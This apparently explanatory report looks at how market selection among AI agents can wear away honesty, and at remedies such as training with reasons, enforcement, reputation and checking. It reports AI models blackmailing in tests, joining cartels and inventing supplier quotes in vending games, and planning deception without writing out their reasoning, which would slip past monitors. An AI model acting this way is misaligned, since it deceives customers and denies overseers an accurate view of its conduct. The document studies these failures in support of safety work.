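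The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. A data set about a tenth of the size lowered the rate by as much, even though in its conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader audit.

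Training a model on examples close to the test can also hide a fault. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that imitated the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviors over others. That is encouraging, but the rewards in this experiment favored harmless conduct. A harder test would reward a model for winning customers and check whether it stays honest. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

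The vending games are an informal test of their methods, which Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 still took part in cartels. Opus 5.5 refused to, but it still invented quotes for suppliers. If Anthropic's training caused that change, it did not also stop this closely related kind of dishonesty.

In line with that pattern, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized well and others didn't. So a developer can't assume that a value restored in one setting will hold in a competitive market, and has to test it there.

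Faults may also become harder to find. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If an agent can plan a deception without writing it out, a developer who reads its written reasoning may think there is nothing to fix.

Known, measurable faults are becoming much easier to repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods reduced all ten faults, worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

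Developers might also prevent some losses by identifying which parts of training cause them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such a method could show whether the rewards favored lying or just good purchasing when a model learns from profitable vending runs.

In the model, *u* can probably be high for faults that developers already measure and want to fix. It is close to zero for faults that nobody has noticed, and for faults that developers would rather keep because they bring in customers.

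### Making values less of a disadvantage

Reducing *s* works even on agents whose developers repair nothing. If *u* is 0.02, lowering *s* from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the long-run share of agents with the value from 40% to 100%.

Enforcement can do this by removing the gain from dishonesty. Suppose lies add 5% to an agent's growth each round and inspectors catch one liar in ten. A penalty that cut the offender's growth by 30% would lower *s* to 0.02, and a 50% penalty would lower it to zero. American law already bans deceptive commercial practices, so the missing part is detection. Companies that provide training services can also help. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune a model for the election task, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

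Reputation can also lower *s*, but only if others can connect an agent with its past conduct. They can't if a dishonest agent can start again under a new name, or if pseudonyms hide which model is which, as in the July vending games. Reputation matters least where honest agents already compete well, as GPT-5.5 did when it won in the arena without deceiving anyone.

Buyers who can check an agent's work may be the most powerful influence. Pilgrim and colleagues used the same selection method in both of their markets, and it raised accuracy to 94% in the market that fined wrong answers. They didn't run a market with both fines and token charges, but their averages suggest that an accurate agent in such a market would pay 283 units more for tokens than a careless one. If the market checked every answer, the accurate agent would also avoid an average of 420 units in fines. Accuracy would therefore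 be an advantage only if the market checked more than about two-thirds of the answers. With a fine of 1,500 units instead of 500, checking 23% would be enough.

Agreements can help agents that want to cooperate but don't trust each other. *CoopEval* (2026) tested arrangements such as contracts in mixed populations of language models that shifted toward the better-performing models. With these arrangements in place, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100%. Some models became less common, so selection among models, not just among prompts, favored cooperation. Even with contracts, GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models failed in a game that required coordination.

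Making agents transparent protects honesty only if other agents then treat the honest ones better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents play games in which they can read each other's programs. The simulation started with equal numbers of three types of agent, with cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximizing objectives. In one of the games, the payoff maximizers took over from most starting mixtures.

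These remedies work best when the victim of a lie is a customer or supplier who can take its business elsewhere, and are much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. For example, a company whose agent invents a death toll to get more attention may please both its advertisers and its readers, and neither has much reason to pay to check the figure. Reputation and contracts would then leave *s* almost unchanged, so preserving the value would depend on enforcement or on continual repair by every developer in the market.
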